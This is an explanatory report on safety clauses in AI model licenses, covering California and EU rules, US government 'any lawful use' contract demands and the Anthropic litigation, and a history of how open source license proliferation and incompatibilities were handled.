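Some policymakers want licenses to help limit the risks of open models. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, asked for comments on those risks. Meta replied that its policy for Llama 2 prohibited specific high-risk uses. The agency's report later mentioned the option of having the government review and approve model licenses before developers release the weights.

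California's AI Transparency Act goes further and requires a particular safety term. AI systems it covers must be able to put a hidden marker in their output that identifies it as AI-generated. A developer who licenses such a system to another company must require by contract that the company keep this ability intact. If the developer learns that the company has removed it, the developer must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the company must then stop using the system. This duty to stop doesn't depend on copyright in the weights, because it is in the statute. A legislature can evidently give a license term force that a developer can't give it alone. But the developer still has to find out about the violation, which remains hard when the weights are on somebody else's computer.

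The EU's AI Act may discourage safety clauses. It requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, but Chae and colleagues explain that this duty generally doesn't apply to models under a "free and open-source license". The exemption mainly affects smaller models, because it isn't available for models with systemic risk, which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

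The Act describes a free and open-source license as one that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. MIT and Apache 2.0 clearly qualify. OpenRAIL-M might not, because it allows only some uses. If a small developer loses the exemption by adding a safety clause, the developer has more paperwork and no obvious benefit. A developer who wants both the clause and the exemption should check the wording against the guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025.

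But losing the exemption would make the restrictions easier to find. The Commission's documentation form includes a model's intended uses and restrictions, so companies that build on the model would get that information directly. Developers with a safety clause may therefore have to explain it in a form that developers who forbid nothing may not have to provide.

### "Any lawful use" in US government contracts

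Large customers have the most direct power over license terms because they can refuse to buy. In 2026, parts of the US government used this power against safety clauses.

The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, issued three memoranda on AI on January 9, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In a passage quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts. LexBlog reported that the department hadn't yet published that language.

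Anthropic refused such a term. OODA Loop's *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* reports that the company wanted to keep restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk". Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" standard but said the agreement included the same two restrictions. The phrase "any lawful use" may therefore mean different things in different contracts, depending on what else the parties agreed to.

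Anthropic challenged the government's response in court, and the two main rulings reached different results. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company because she considered the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the ruling left the department free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from somebody else. Anthropic had also filed what Fortune's *Judge* (2026) describes as a separate, narrower case with the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. That court upheld the designation in September, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

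Both cases were about what the government may do to a company that insists on a safety clause, not whether a developer can enforce one against someone who breaks it. They still matter to other developers, who now have to consider that they could lose more than a single contract by keeping a safety clause. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website for technology companies, reports that a presidential memorandum in June also allowed the government to end contracts with vendors that restrict military use.

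The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, made a similar demand in March. It published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause that officials would have to include in AI contracts. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* explains that the draft gave the government an irrevocable license to use a vendor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA dropped this license in June after industry objected. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revised draft let the government use a model only for the purposes and work defined in the contract.

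The final clause took effect on October 19. It generally takes precedence over a vendor's conflicting policies and terms of service, including click-through terms, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Suppose an agency buys a chatbot to answer questions about pensions. If the June limit still applies, the agency can't use the chatbot for surveillance under that contract. But if the clause and the vendor's AUP conflict over how the agency uses the chatbot to answer pension questions, the clause normally takes precedence.

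In 2026, the Department of War sought to make vendors permit any lawful use under military contracts. GSA chose a narrower clause that still overrides conflicting terms, so the US government did not adopt a single any-lawful-use rule for every vendor. Both approaches make terms more uniform, partly by removing the vendor's restrictions.

This puts companies that resell other developers' models in a difficult position, because they can waive their own terms but not Meta's or BigScience's. Baker Botts describes a company with 200 employees that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, it would have had to vouch for its AI provider's compliance, even though it couldn't negotiate the provider's click-through terms. The final version is less demanding. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final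 requirements reach subcontractors only if they handle government data, and that the contractor must use "best efforts" to vet them. Even so, such a company would find it easiest to build on a model with no safety clause.

GSA's clause also gives vendors seven days to report any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails, Will writes, and lets the government suspend use of the model at any time. Contractors must pass the relevant duties on to subcontractors, collect statements of compliance from them, and report material violations within 72 hours, according to Wiley. OpenRAIL-M has a similar pass-through duty, but under GSA's clause the party that wants compliance is also the customer and can stop paying.

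### What uniform wording would change

Uniform wording could help with some of the smaller problems in court, but not the two largest, because it can't create a copyright in weights or make someone agree to terms she never saw. In *Jacobsen*, the court relied partly on the words "provided that", which showed that the permission depended on the terms. A standard clause could use such words consistently. After one ruling on the clause, everyone who uses it would also know how courts would probably treat it, whereas a ruling on BigScience's ban on disparaging people would be of little help in predicting how a court would treat Meta's ban on facilitating harassment. But one ruling against a standard clause would weaken every license that contains it.

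Standard clauses would give platforms some convenience. A site could check automatically whether a derivative still has its parent's clause, and its moderators would have fewer texts to interpret. But a site that wants to keep out models made for harassment can write its own rule, which would also cover models under MIT and Apache 2.0. That rule would apply uniformly across the site without any developer having to change its license.

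Regulators could use standard clauses more effectively than bespoke ones, because they can approve or require a standard text by name. The European Commission, for instance, could decide once whether a standard clause banning weapons use is compatible with the open-source exemption, and every small developer could then rely on that decision. With bespoke terms, each developer has to work out compatibility alone, and many would probably choose the MIT license to be safe.

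Buyers need standard clauses least, because they can write their own, as GSA did. Standard clauses would mainly help them sort models faster, whether they want a restriction or want to avoid one. A hospital could require a standard clause on medical advice in the license of every model it buys, and the Department of War could reject every model whose license has a standard clause against military use.

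## How open source licenses multiplied and what reduced their number

Most open source licenses still exist but go unused. Developers were already ignoring them before anyone organized an effort to reduce their number. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had approved 58 licenses by early 2005 and lists about twice as many on its website today, yet one license, MIT, now covers about two-thirds of licensed projects.

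### Why companies wrote their own licenses

Before 1998, most open source developers used the GPL, the LGPL (a milder version of the GPL), BSD or MIT, according to CRN's *GPL 3 Eyed As Way To Slow Proliferation Of Open-Source Licenses*. Then Netscape decided to publish the code of its web browser and wrote the Mozilla Public License (MPL) for it. *Creating the License*, an account of that project, says nobody wanted to draft a new license. Netscape did so because no company had released proprietary software under a free license before, and the browser contained other companies' code. The license also had to be acceptable to both open source developers and the commercial software world, as Mozilla's *Why was the MPL created?* explains.

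According to a book on Safari Books Online, Apple, Nokia and Sun were among the companies that adapted the MPL for themselves. The OSI later classified all three licenses as ones that nobody else could reuse. If a license names one company as the owner of the code, for example, another developer has to rewrite it before using it, which creates another license. People in the field call a license a "vanity license" if its author had little reason to write it except to have their own.

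People in the industry gave different reasons for the new licenses. Sun's Common Development and Distribution License (CDDL) was another adaptation of the MPL. When Sun announced it, the company said it had reviewed the approved licenses, found none that met its needs and "reluctantly" drafted its own, as quoted in *HP Calls For Sun and IBM to Remove OSS Licenses* (2005). Martin Fink, who ran the Linux business at Sun's competitor HP, thought companies made small changes to popular licenses so they could put their own names on them. The analyst Gordon Haff blamed the GPL, telling CRN that its limits on combining code drove companies to look for alternatives.

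The Open Source Initiative (OSI) also encouraged new licenses. *The License Proliferation Project* (OSI, 2006) describes how the OSI invited people to submit their own license if no existing one suited them. The OSI received hundreds of submissions and approved about 60.

Some people probably wrote new licenses because they didn't know any better. Wheeler (2008), in *FLOSS License Proliferation*, suggests that programmers who knew little about copyright asked their employers' lawyers for a license, and that the lawyers didn't know users avoid unfamiliar ones. He had tried to get CVC3, a program for checking software, into the Fedora version of Linux. Its license was almost BSD, but an added clause, as he read it, made anyone who shared the program pay the developers' legal expenses, even if the developers had broken the law. Another clause required anyone who changed the code to rename the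 program, which wouldn't compile without changes. Fedora's legal team was reluctant to accept the license.

### Three complaints about too many licenses

By 2005, large companies were complaining loudly about the number of open source licenses. Fink called 60 licenses "a matrix of hell" and wanted fewer than ten in mainstream use. Marten Mickos, then head of the database company MySQL, disagreed. He was paraphrased as saying that 1,000 commercial packages have 1,000 licenses while 1,000 open source packages have only 50, and that this is a success. In *An explanation of the difficulty of solving licenseproliferation in one sentence*, Fink (2005) replied that the comparison was misleading because open source is about sharing source code. This seems right, since licenses need to work together when someone combines 1,000 programs into one, but not when someone only runs them.

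The Open Source Initiative (OSI) set up a committee in 2004, after some of its constituents asked it to remove unused licenses. The committee found that people meant different things by "license proliferation" (OSI, *Report of License Proliferation Committee and draft FAQ*, 2006). Individuals and small companies generally complained that there were too many licenses to choose from. Larger companies complained that some licenses didn't work together, and that products with many components came with too many licenses to read and understand.

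A list of recommended licenses mainly helps people choose a license. It does little for a company whose product already contains code under 30 licenses, because the company didn't choose them. It also doesn't guarantee that the licenses on the list will work together. The committee's group of popular licenses included both the GPL and the CDDL, which are incompatible.

### Why the committee didn't rank the licenses

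The committee started by sorting licenses into "recommended", "non-recommended" and "other", but gave this up. It wrote in its report that such judgments were a matter for the OSI's board. Diane Peters, a committee member, gave another reason in an interview with Galli (2006) for *Open-Source Licenses Get Categorized, Not Ranked*, saying that different businesses had different needs and no single license served everyone equally well. John Cowan, another member, wrote in an email quoted by Smith (2012) in *license committee* that he alone was willing to call a license bad.

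These accounts are compatible. A committee can sincerely believe that needs differ and also be reluctant to insult the organizations whose licenses it is judging. It ended up sorting the 58 licenses into groups that were mostly descriptive:

| Group | Number of licenses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Popular, widely used or with strong communities | 9 | MIT, Apache 2.0, GPL |
| Special purpose | 3 | NASA's license |
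| Redundant with more popular licenses | 9 | Fair License, X.Net License |
| Non-reusable | 24 | Apple's, Nokia's and Sun's licenses |
| Other | 5 | zlib/libpng License |
| Superseded by a newer version | 4 | MPL 1.0 |
| Voluntarily retired | 4 | Intel Open Source License |

The popular group was defined loosely enough to include the MPL, the CDDL and the Eclipse Public License (EPL). Google's *Standing Against License Proliferation* (2008) observed that people very rarely chose these licenses unless they belonged to the Mozilla, Sun or Eclipse communities. The draft FAQ still urged people to consider the nine popular licenses first, according to Tech Monitor.

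The report also covered two ways to limit new licenses. The first was a set of three approval tests that the OSI had suggested in 2005. A license must not duplicate an existing one, must be clear and simple, and must be reusable by other people. The second was a "license wizard", a website that volunteers at two California universities were building. A developer would enter the features she wanted, such as copyleft with an explicit patent grant, and the site would list the approved licenses that matched or nearly matched. The committee hoped that people who found a suitable license this way wouldn't write a new one.

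### What the committee changed

The committee's report doesn't seem to have led many authors to retire their licenses. McCoy Smith, a former committee member, wrote in 2012 that as far as he knew, it hadn't led to the withdrawal of a significant number. Authors had already given up at least three of the four retired licenses by September 2005, ten months before the report came out. Intel asked the OSI to remove its license because few developers outside the company had adopted it in five years, according to Wagner's *OSI Tackles License ‘Explosion’* (2005). Sun and the Jabber Software Foundation followed, according to eWeek's *One More License Down, Fifty More to Go* (2005).

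Sun's decision is the most interesting of these because people used the license it retired, which was one of two covering the office suite OpenOffice.org. Neowin reported that in an August 2005 conference speech, Fink praised Intel and called on IBM and Sun to drop their licenses. Sun retired one by mid-September. Public pressure may have helped, though Sun kept the CDDL, and IBM's license was still on the list when the committee reported.

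Smith also had the impression that fewer new licenses had appeared since 2006, although he didn't know whether the report was responsible. The OSI's figures support this. It approved its first 58 licenses in about seven years, or roughly eight a year. *The Software Heritage License Dataset (2022 Edition)* (Gonzalez-Barahona, Montes-Leon and colleagues, 2023) reports that the OSI listed 96 in October 2022, including 28 that were superseded or retired. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI Adopts SPDX IDs for License URLs* has a more recent table with about 120 entries, including retired licenses and separate versions. The two lists may use slightly different counting rules, but both imply an average of only two or three additions a year since 2006.

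The approval tests could have caused this slowdown by giving the OSI grounds to refuse near-copies. But the slowdown might have happened anyway, since most companies that wanted their own license in 2000 had one by 2006. The tests also still allow licenses that closely resemble existing ones. For example, in 2025 the OSI approved the OSC License, which deals with uncertainty about how the MIT license works under German law, according to the Open Source Initiative's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

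All 24 non-reusable licenses still have pages on the OSI's site. The four retired licenses have pages too, so a page isn't an endorsement, but the pages show how little the committee shortened the list. Peters had told Galli that the goal was only to steer people toward a smaller number of licenses, never to eliminate any.

### Google Code's short list

Google took a stricter approach when it opened a site for hosting open source projects in 2006, accepting only seven license options. Google says two employees chose the first six in 15 minutes, and a colleague later pointed out that they had forgotten the seventh, the combination of licenses used by the Perl programming community. Google added version 3 of the GPL in 2007.

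By May 2008, the site had nearly 100,000 projects. The GPL covered 42.6 percent of them, Apache 2.0 covered 25.8 percent, and the MPL covered only 2.7 percent. Google announced that it would stop accepting the MPL for new projects, but restored it about three months later and also added the EPL (*Mozilla and Eclipse Licenses Now Available for Hosting Users*, 2008). Google still considered the EPL too similar to other licenses, but the Eclipse Foundation and its developers had been asking for it, and Google didn't want to turn away such a large community. In 2010, Google opened the site to other open source licenses. It said it thought it had made its point, and that it had never liked rejecting projects under good licenses such as zlib or the AGPL (Google, 2010).

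Google's short list probably had little effect on which licenses people used overall. SourceForge, a competing site, accepted all of the dozens of OSI-approved licenses, yet 88 percent of its projects were under the GPL, the LGPL or BSD, according to a figure Wheeler quotes from the open source executive Matt Asay. Developers who disliked Google's list could also go to SourceForge, so the projects on Google's site don't show how many developers chose a different license because of the list.

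### Defaults and company lawyers

Defaults have a clearer effect. For many years, npm, the main system for sharing JavaScript packages, filled in the ISC license (a short permissive license) when a developer created a new package. RedMonk's *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026) found that ISC was 31 times more common in a collection of package registries, most of whose packages come from npm, than on GitHub. The npm default is the most plausible explanation for the difference.

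GitHub had less influence because it offered a choice of licenses rather than a default. GitHub's *Choosing an Open Source License* (2013) introduced a license picker for new projects and a website that explains what each license requires, permits and forbids. The share of projects with any license jumped, and so did the use of the three licenses GitHub featured (MIT, Apache and the GPL). But GitHub (2015) also reported that the relative shares of the licenses had otherwise been steady for six years. The picker seems to have persuaded some people to add a license, but it didn't much change which licenses were popular. Even then, only about 20 percent of projects had a license.

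Company policy is the hardest of these influences to measure. In *Three new proposed OSD terms*, Nelson (2005) wrote that Fink could deploy software at HP only if the company's IT department had approved its license. Another participant replied that HP had the resources to review 100 or 200 licenses. It could, but a small supplier that wants HP's business has a good reason to pick a license HP already knows. *An explanation of the difficulty of solving licenseproliferation in one sentence* (Dixon, 2005) is a reply to an email from Stormy Peters, who handled this work at HP. She made a similar point, saying that Fink wanted fewer licenses so that more people would adopt open source software, not to save himself work.

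### SPDX and the growing list of names

SPDX's license list, which dates from 2011, gives each license a short, fixed identifier, such as "Apache-2.0". BARTOC's *SPDX License List* explains that the aim is to identify licenses reliably. The list does nothing to discourage new licenses, and it grew from 498 licenses in October 2022, according to Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues, to 695 active entries in February 2026, according to spdx_expression's *SPDX License List Data*.

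SPDX identifiers remove variety that has no legal meaning. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues collected 6.9 million different license files from an archive of public code, and most of the variety they examined came from copyright lines, blank spaces, capital letters and the like. A program can recognize that a great many of these files are the MIT license with different names at the top. SPDX therefore helps with the complaint that there is too much for companies to read, even though the number of licenses keeps rising.

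### Concentration then and now

Use of open source licenses was already heavily concentrated by the time the committee finished its work, and it still is. What changed most was which license came first:

| Sample | Most common license | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google Code, May 2008 | GPL (versions 2 and 3) | 42.6% |
| Black Duck, January 2010 | GPL version 2 | 46% |
| GitHub, March 2015 | MIT | 44.7% |
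| Black Duck, January 2017 | MIT | 29% |
| World of Code, published June 2026 | MIT | 65% |

The figures come from a survey by Black Duck, a software company, and RedMonk used them to compare 2010 with 2017. The combined share of GPL version 2, MIT and Apache 2.0 rose only from 59 to 63 percent of the sample, but MIT and Apache grew relative to the GPL. Outsiders couldn't check how Black Duck got its numbers (Williamson, 2009, *Black Duck Report is Meaningless Without Source Code*).

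*The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) provides the most complete count. It uses World of Code, a research database covering 131 million public software projects, and finds no license in 83 percent of them. The rest used 597 different licenses, but the top 50 accounted for 98.92 percent. Model licenses are also concentrated, with 11 covering 90 percent of licensed models on Hugging Face. The 65 percent for MIT suggests that software licenses have become more concentrated since 2008, but the samples in the table differ too much to prove it.

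### How a long list coexists with a few popular licenses

A single organization can add a license to the list, but removing one is difficult. The OSI can't stop people from using a license, and existing code stays under a license even if the license's author retires it. Relicensing that code may require every contributor's agreement, which Wheeler describes as extremely difficult for some projects. The list therefore keeps growing even if hardly anyone chooses the older licenses for new work.

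New projects tend to use the same licenses as earlier ones. Jahanshahi and colleagues compare the spread of licenses to contagion because developers who don't know or care about the differences pick a license they have seen before. Each project that picks MIT makes it a little more familiar to the next developer. People with strong convictions behave differently. Although new projects now choose copyleft less often, only about 8 percent of projects that had ever used a copyleft license had dropped it by their latest version, compared with about a quarter for several other license types.

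Asay concluded in 2008 that the market had solved the problem, because so few licenses were in regular use. Wheeler agreed that few were in regular use but thought the problem remained, since people kept releasing new programs under incompatible licenses. Wheeler has the better argument, because rare licenses accumulate in large products. *From One to Hundreds* (2020) scanned 1,552 JavaScript projects and found 434 licenses. Half the projects had two or fewer, but Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, had 252. In Jahanshahi and colleagues' data, only about 1 percent of projects fall outside the top 50 licenses, but that is more than 200,000 projects.

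### Which of these causes could act on AI model terms

Defaults could spread a standard safety clause faster than anything else. If Hugging Face preselected a license containing such a clause whenever someone uploaded a model, many people would probably keep it, as many npm users kept the default ISC license. They might not read it, though, since most people who choose MIT on Hugging Face don't even include the license text.

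Imitation could also help. Alibaba and Moonshot AI already use nearly the same wording in some of their commercial clauses, and a well-drafted safety clause in a popular model's license could become a template, as the MPL did. The risk is that companies would each make their own changes to the clause, as those that borrowed the MPL did.

Fixed identifiers would be fairly easy to copy from SPDX. They would help software recognize safety clauses, but they wouldn't give any developer a reason to give up its own wording.

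Pressure from company lawyers would probably reduce the number of bespoke model licenses by steering companies toward licenses without safety clauses. A lawyer who dislikes unfamiliar terms can tell engineers to use a model under MIT or Apache 2.0. Familiar licenses like these gave companies much of what they needed for open source software, but they have no safety clauses for models. A standard safety clause would have to become familiar to lawyers before their pressure could favor it.

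A hosting site could refuse models with custom license terms, but Google's experience with the Eclipse community suggests that the site would soon make exceptions. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would have to turn away Meta's Llama and some of Google's Gemma models, which many of its users want.

The OSI's approval process can't standardize safety clauses under its current rules, because the Open Source Definition excludes restrictions on use. The OSI had influence over companies because they wanted to call their software open source. *The Curse of Open Source License Proliferation* (Hinkle, 2008) reports that SugarCRM, which makes customer management software, sought acceptance for its own version of the MPL and failed to get it. No label for models with safety clauses is nearly as attractive, so an organization that set similar tests for them would have little to withhold from a developer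 who ignored it.

Software developers also disagreed about fewer things than AI developers do. Google advised people to choose between GPL version 3 and Apache 2.0 according to their philosophy, and most projects could use one or the other. Safety clauses cover many separate harms, so familiarity might lead AI developers to adopt common wording on harassment, but it wouldn't settle whether to allow military use.

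Even if most developers converged, a few important models could keep their own terms. RedMonk found that licenses that make source code public but restrict its commercial use are too rare to measure reliably, yet they matter because MongoDB, a widely used database, has one. Some companies that adopted restrictive terms have returned to open source licenses. Elastic, which makes search software, left Apache 2.0 in 2021 for terms that stopped cloud companies from selling its product as a service, then added the AGPL, an open source license, in 2024. Elastic could return because the AGPL requires companies that offer a modified version as a hosted service to share their changes, which solved part of its problem.

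## How incompatible open source licenses were made to work together

Open source developers fixed most of the conflicts between their popular licenses by persuading those who had the right to loosen the terms to do so. These were the universities, foundations and software projects that owned the code or published the licenses. The Open Source Initiative's committee could only urge people not to mix licenses that "do not play well together".

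### The BSD advertising clause

Until 1999, the license for the Berkeley Software Distribution (BSD), a version of Unix from the University of California, required every advertisement that mentioned the software to include a sentence crediting the university. Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF), publisher of the GPL, recalls in *The BSD License Problem* that the clause caused no particular trouble until other developers copied it and replaced the university's name with their own. In a 1997 version of NetBSD, an operating system with code from many sources, he counted 75 different sentences, enough to fill a page of an advertisement.

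If those developers had copied the clause word for word, one sentence would have satisfied all of them. Instead, small differences in wording turned a harmless clause into a burden. The clause also conflicted with the GPL, which bans further restrictions of this kind.

Stallman asked developers one at a time to drop the clause. The university agreed in 1999, after a dean, Hal Varian, had spent two years discussing it with the administration. In a single letter, *BSD Change 1999*, Hoskins (1999) told everyone who had any version of BSD that the clause was "hereby deleted in its entirety". Because the university owned the code and was giving up a demand, the letter also covered copies that people already had. That November, Merrill (1999), in *Patch to update BSD license*, removed the clause from three files in GCC, a widely used compiler, and cited the letter as his authority.

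The letter did not remove the clauses that other developers had adapted, because only those developers could delete them. The NetBSD Foundation deleted its own clause in 2008. *The NetBSD Foundation Moves to a Two Clause BSD License* (Crooks, 2008) announced the change, which affected 7,104 files. The foundation could do this alone because contributors had assigned their copyright to it. Crooks wrote that the clause had kept some people from using the code in commercial products, while others had ignored it.

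Some authors have taken even longer to drop the BSD advertising clause. In 2025, Spinellis removed it from a text-editing program he wrote in the 1980s (*I'm removing the BSD advertising clause*). By then, a test file with the clause was in most Linux distributions.

### Apache 2.0 and version 2 of the GPL

Under Apache 2.0, people who sue over patents in the software lose the patent rights the license gave them. People who redistribute the software with a warranty must also protect the original developers from any resulting claims. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License v2.0 and GPL Compatibility* explains that the Free Software Foundation (FSF) considers these terms restrictions that version 2 of the GPL lacks. In the FSF's view, nobody may distribute a program that combines Apache code with code licensed only under GPL version 2.

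This time, the GPL's publisher, the FSF, made the repair. It was already writing version 3, and Stallman said in January 2006 that he believed he had made it compatible with the Apache License, according to eWEEK's *Are GPLv3 and Apache 2 Incompatible?* He was wrong, because the FSF had solved the patent problem but overlooked the indemnification clause. Tech Monitor reported that the FSF apologized to the Apache community in 2007. The FSF fixed the problem before the final version came out that summer, and Webster (2007), in *Apache Foundation Co-Founder Likes GPLv3*, welcomed the result as one of the license's "unsung features".

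Section 7 of GPL version 3 lists the few kinds of extra terms that someone may add to code under that license, including certain indemnification terms. It lets recipients remove any other added restriction, which would include a ban on harmful uses.

A project under GPL version 3 can include Apache code, but an Apache project can't include GPL code, because the Apache Software Foundation requires all its software to be under Apache 2.0. The foundation also refuses to offer its software under a choice of licenses, since it thinks that would obscure the terms on which contributors agreed to work together.

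As soon as version 3 of the GPL was released, anyone could add Apache-licensed code to a program licensed under "version 2 or any later version" by treating the program as being under version 3. Programs licensed under version 2 alone, such as the Linux kernel, still could not include Apache-licensed code.

### Mozilla's three licenses and MPL 2.0

Mozilla's old license, MPL 1.1, required modified Mozilla files to stay under the MPL, while the GPL requires the whole program to be under the GPL. The Free Software Foundation therefore considered the two incompatible. Mozilla wasn't sure anyone could win a lawsuit over this, but it wanted to remove the doubt for developers who hoped to use its code in GPL programs.

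Mozilla offered its code under the MPL, the GPL and the LGPL, and let each recipient choose. It included the LGPL because developers of LGPL libraries would otherwise have had to put the combined work under the GPL. Mozilla decided against amending the MPL because that would take longer and could affect other developers who used the license. It also rejected permissive licenses because it wanted people to keep sharing their changes.

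Offering new licenses required permission from everyone who owned part of the code. The Mozilla Foundation could relicense code under the Netscape Public License itself, because it had inherited the relicensing right that license gave Netscape. For the rest, Mozilla had to find the contributors. About 300 people replied, and over 99 percent of them agreed, according to Mozilla's *Have You Seen These Hackers?*, a web page asking the public to help find the others. One of the last two missing was "Uncle George", who had contributed a fix in 1998.

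Mozilla began requiring new contributors to agree to the relicensing in September 2001. In August 2004, Markham (2004), who handled the work, still had about 2 percent of the main program's code to relicense, in files whose license notices his script couldn't read. The relicensing ended in March 2006. In *Mozilla relicensing complete*, Lionel (2006) wrote that he had almost given up hope, and noticed that the web page still listed two missing contributors.

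The triple license let anyone publish changes under the GPL alone, and Mozilla then couldn't use them. Villa, the lawyer who led the work on MPL 2.0, explains in *MPL 2.0, copyleft, and license compatibility* how the new version limits this problem. MPL 2.0 names the GPL, LGPL and AGPL as "Secondary Licenses". If a developer combines an MPL file with an existing program under one of them, she may distribute the file under that license as well as the MPL. Recipients may then choose either license. She can't drop the MPL just because she prefers the GPL, so Mozilla has at least one chance to incorporate her changes.

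Mozilla could adopt MPL 2.0 without repeating its search for contributors, which had taken more than four years. As Mozilla's *About MPL 2.0* points out, a sentence in MPL 1.1 already let anyone redistribute the code under a later version of the license. Mozilla planned to replace the license notices with a script, on a day when it would accept no other changes.

This shortcut doesn't cover code that had been licensed only under MPL 1.1. Under the text in the Open Source Initiative's *Mozilla Public License 2.0* (2012), that code stays incompatible with the GPL even after an upgrade to MPL 2.0. This seems fair, since its developers had never agreed to GPL terms. Developers of new code can also opt out of GPL compatibility by attaching a notice.

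### OpenSSL's search for its contributors

OpenSSL is a library that programs use to encrypt internet traffic. Its old license had its own advertising clauses and a sentence stating that people could not simply copy the code and put it under another license, including the GPL. Meeker (2018) calls that sentence "mysterious" in *OpenSSL Moves to Apache 2.0 Software License*.

The conflict made a lot of work for Debian, a version of Linux run by volunteers. Debian did not allow GPL programs to link to OpenSSL unless their licenses included an explicit exception, according to its *possible-gpl-code-linked-with-openssl*. A message in the mailing list thread *License change agreement* describes how Debian asked developers to add exceptions to their licenses. It also describes how Debian kept several versions of curl, a tool for transferring data, each built with a different encryption library,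 so that every program could use one with a suitable license.

OpenSSL decided to move to Apache 2.0 and began requiring contributor agreements in 2015. OpenSSL's *Licensing Update* (2017) announced a campaign to contact nearly 400 past contributors, with a website listing every email address in the project's history. The project's email treated silence as consent, and Dexter (2017) objected to this in *OpenSSL Relicensing*.

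Fewer than a dozen people had refused by June 2017. OpenSSL's *Removing some code* (2017) explains how the project dealt with their contributions. A script found 86 commits (recorded changes to the code) that mentioned these people. The team set aside obvious errors and copies made for older releases, then read each of the remaining 43. Sixteen concerned configuration data that the project had since rewritten, nine only mentioned the person in a comment, seven were too small for copyright, and one was a false match. The project removed the code from the other ten and asked the community to write replacements.

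By March 2018, more than 600 people had replied and over 98 percent of them had agreed to the relicensing, according to OpenSSL's *Seeking Last Group of Contributors* (2018). Only 59 of more than 32,300 commits still lacked an answer. Meeker reported in December that the relicensing was complete.

After three years of collecting signatures, the switch to Apache 2.0 solved the problem for version 3 of the GPL but not for version 2. When Debian was preparing to adopt OpenSSL 3.0, Biebl (2021) warned that programs licensed only under version 2 could have trouble. Wise (2021) replied that the change could only improve matters, since most of those programs already had an exception. Sebastian (2021), in *OpenSSL 3.0*, thought these exceptions still applied because they referred to OpenSSL by name. He added that Debian now considered OpenSSL a system library, which gets special treatment under the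 GPL. Debian therefore relied on exceptions and a favorable reading of the GPL for the programs that Apache 2.0 did not help.

### ZFS on Linux

The file storage system ZFS has the same kind of license conflict that Mozilla's old code had, but nobody has fixed it. Sun released ZFS under the CDDL, which requires CDDL files to stay under the CDDL, while the Linux kernel is under version 2 of the GPL. Kuhn and Sandler (*GPL Violations Related to Combining ZFS and Linux*, 2016) believe Sun chose an incompatible license to keep its technology out of Linux.

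The dispute became public in 2016, when Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, decided to ship ZFS as a ready-to-run kernel module. Kirkland (2016) defended the decision for Canonical in *ZFS Licensing and Linux*, arguing that the GPL covers works derived from Linux and that ZFS clearly derives from Sun's operating system instead. Kühn and Sandler, writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that enforces the GPL, replied that a module and the kernel form a combined work when distributed in binary form. They considered Canonical's module an infringement of copyright in Linux and possibly in ZFS.

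Other experts were also divided. The FSF agreed with the Software Freedom Conservancy. The Software Freedom Law Center, which advises open source projects, took a third position, which RedMonk says depends on a particular view of the GPL's intent. Kühn and Sandler conceded that no court had ruled on the exact question.

Debian and Ubuntu each found a way to offer ZFS anyway. Debian distributes only the source code, in a separate part of its archive, and users build the module themselves. Kühn and Sandler found no clause in either license that forbids this. Ubuntu chose to distribute the module already built, and Ubuntu's *Linux kernel 7.0 support* (2026) shows that it was still updating its ZFS package ten years later. Canonical has tolerated the uncertainty, but a more cautious company might not want to.

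Oracle, which bought Sun, could have ended most of the dispute in 2016 by giving permission, much as Berkeley did with the advertising clause. It owned most of the code, and Kühn and Sandler expected the other contributors to agree. This would be harder now because the code has other owners, including the companies Nexenta and Delphix, according to Debian's copyright file for ZFS. Oracle could publish a new CDDL that is compatible with the GPL, but the software company FOSSA explains that the CDDL lets developers rule out later versions for their code. A forum commenter called ryao writes that contributors to OpenZFS, the version used on Linux, did so. This is weak evidence, but if ryao is right, a new CDDL wouldn't cover their work. Changing the Linux kernel's license would be even harder, because the kernel has thousands of contributors and its license has no "or later" term.

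### "Good, not Evil" and the Hippocratic License

The closest software precedent for a custom safety clause comes from Douglas Crockford, who popularized the JSON data format. He added a sentence to the MIT license for his own code saying that people must use the software "for Good, not Evil". The rule was short and hard to disagree with, but many organizations rejected it.

The FSF classifies the JSON license as nonfree because it restricts use. It acknowledges that the restriction might be unenforceable but won't assume that it is. Debian and Fedora also treat the license as nonfree. In 2009, Google Code refused to host a project based on another Crockford program whose license had the same clause, and the project's developer moved it to GitHub. Crockford liked to tell audiences that IBM's lawyers had asked him for an exception, and that he gave "IBM, its customers, partners, and minions"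 permission to use his software for evil.

The Apache Software Foundation at first let its projects use Crockford's Java library. In November 2016, it moved the JSON license to its list of forbidden licenses and gave projects already using the library until April 2017 to replace it. The developers of PHP, a programming language, had already replaced code under this license with a new version. Crockford's Java library moved to the public domain in 2022.

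A more precisely worded ban might have satisfied IBM's lawyers, because they could have told what it covered. The FSF would still have objected, because it opposes any restriction on use.

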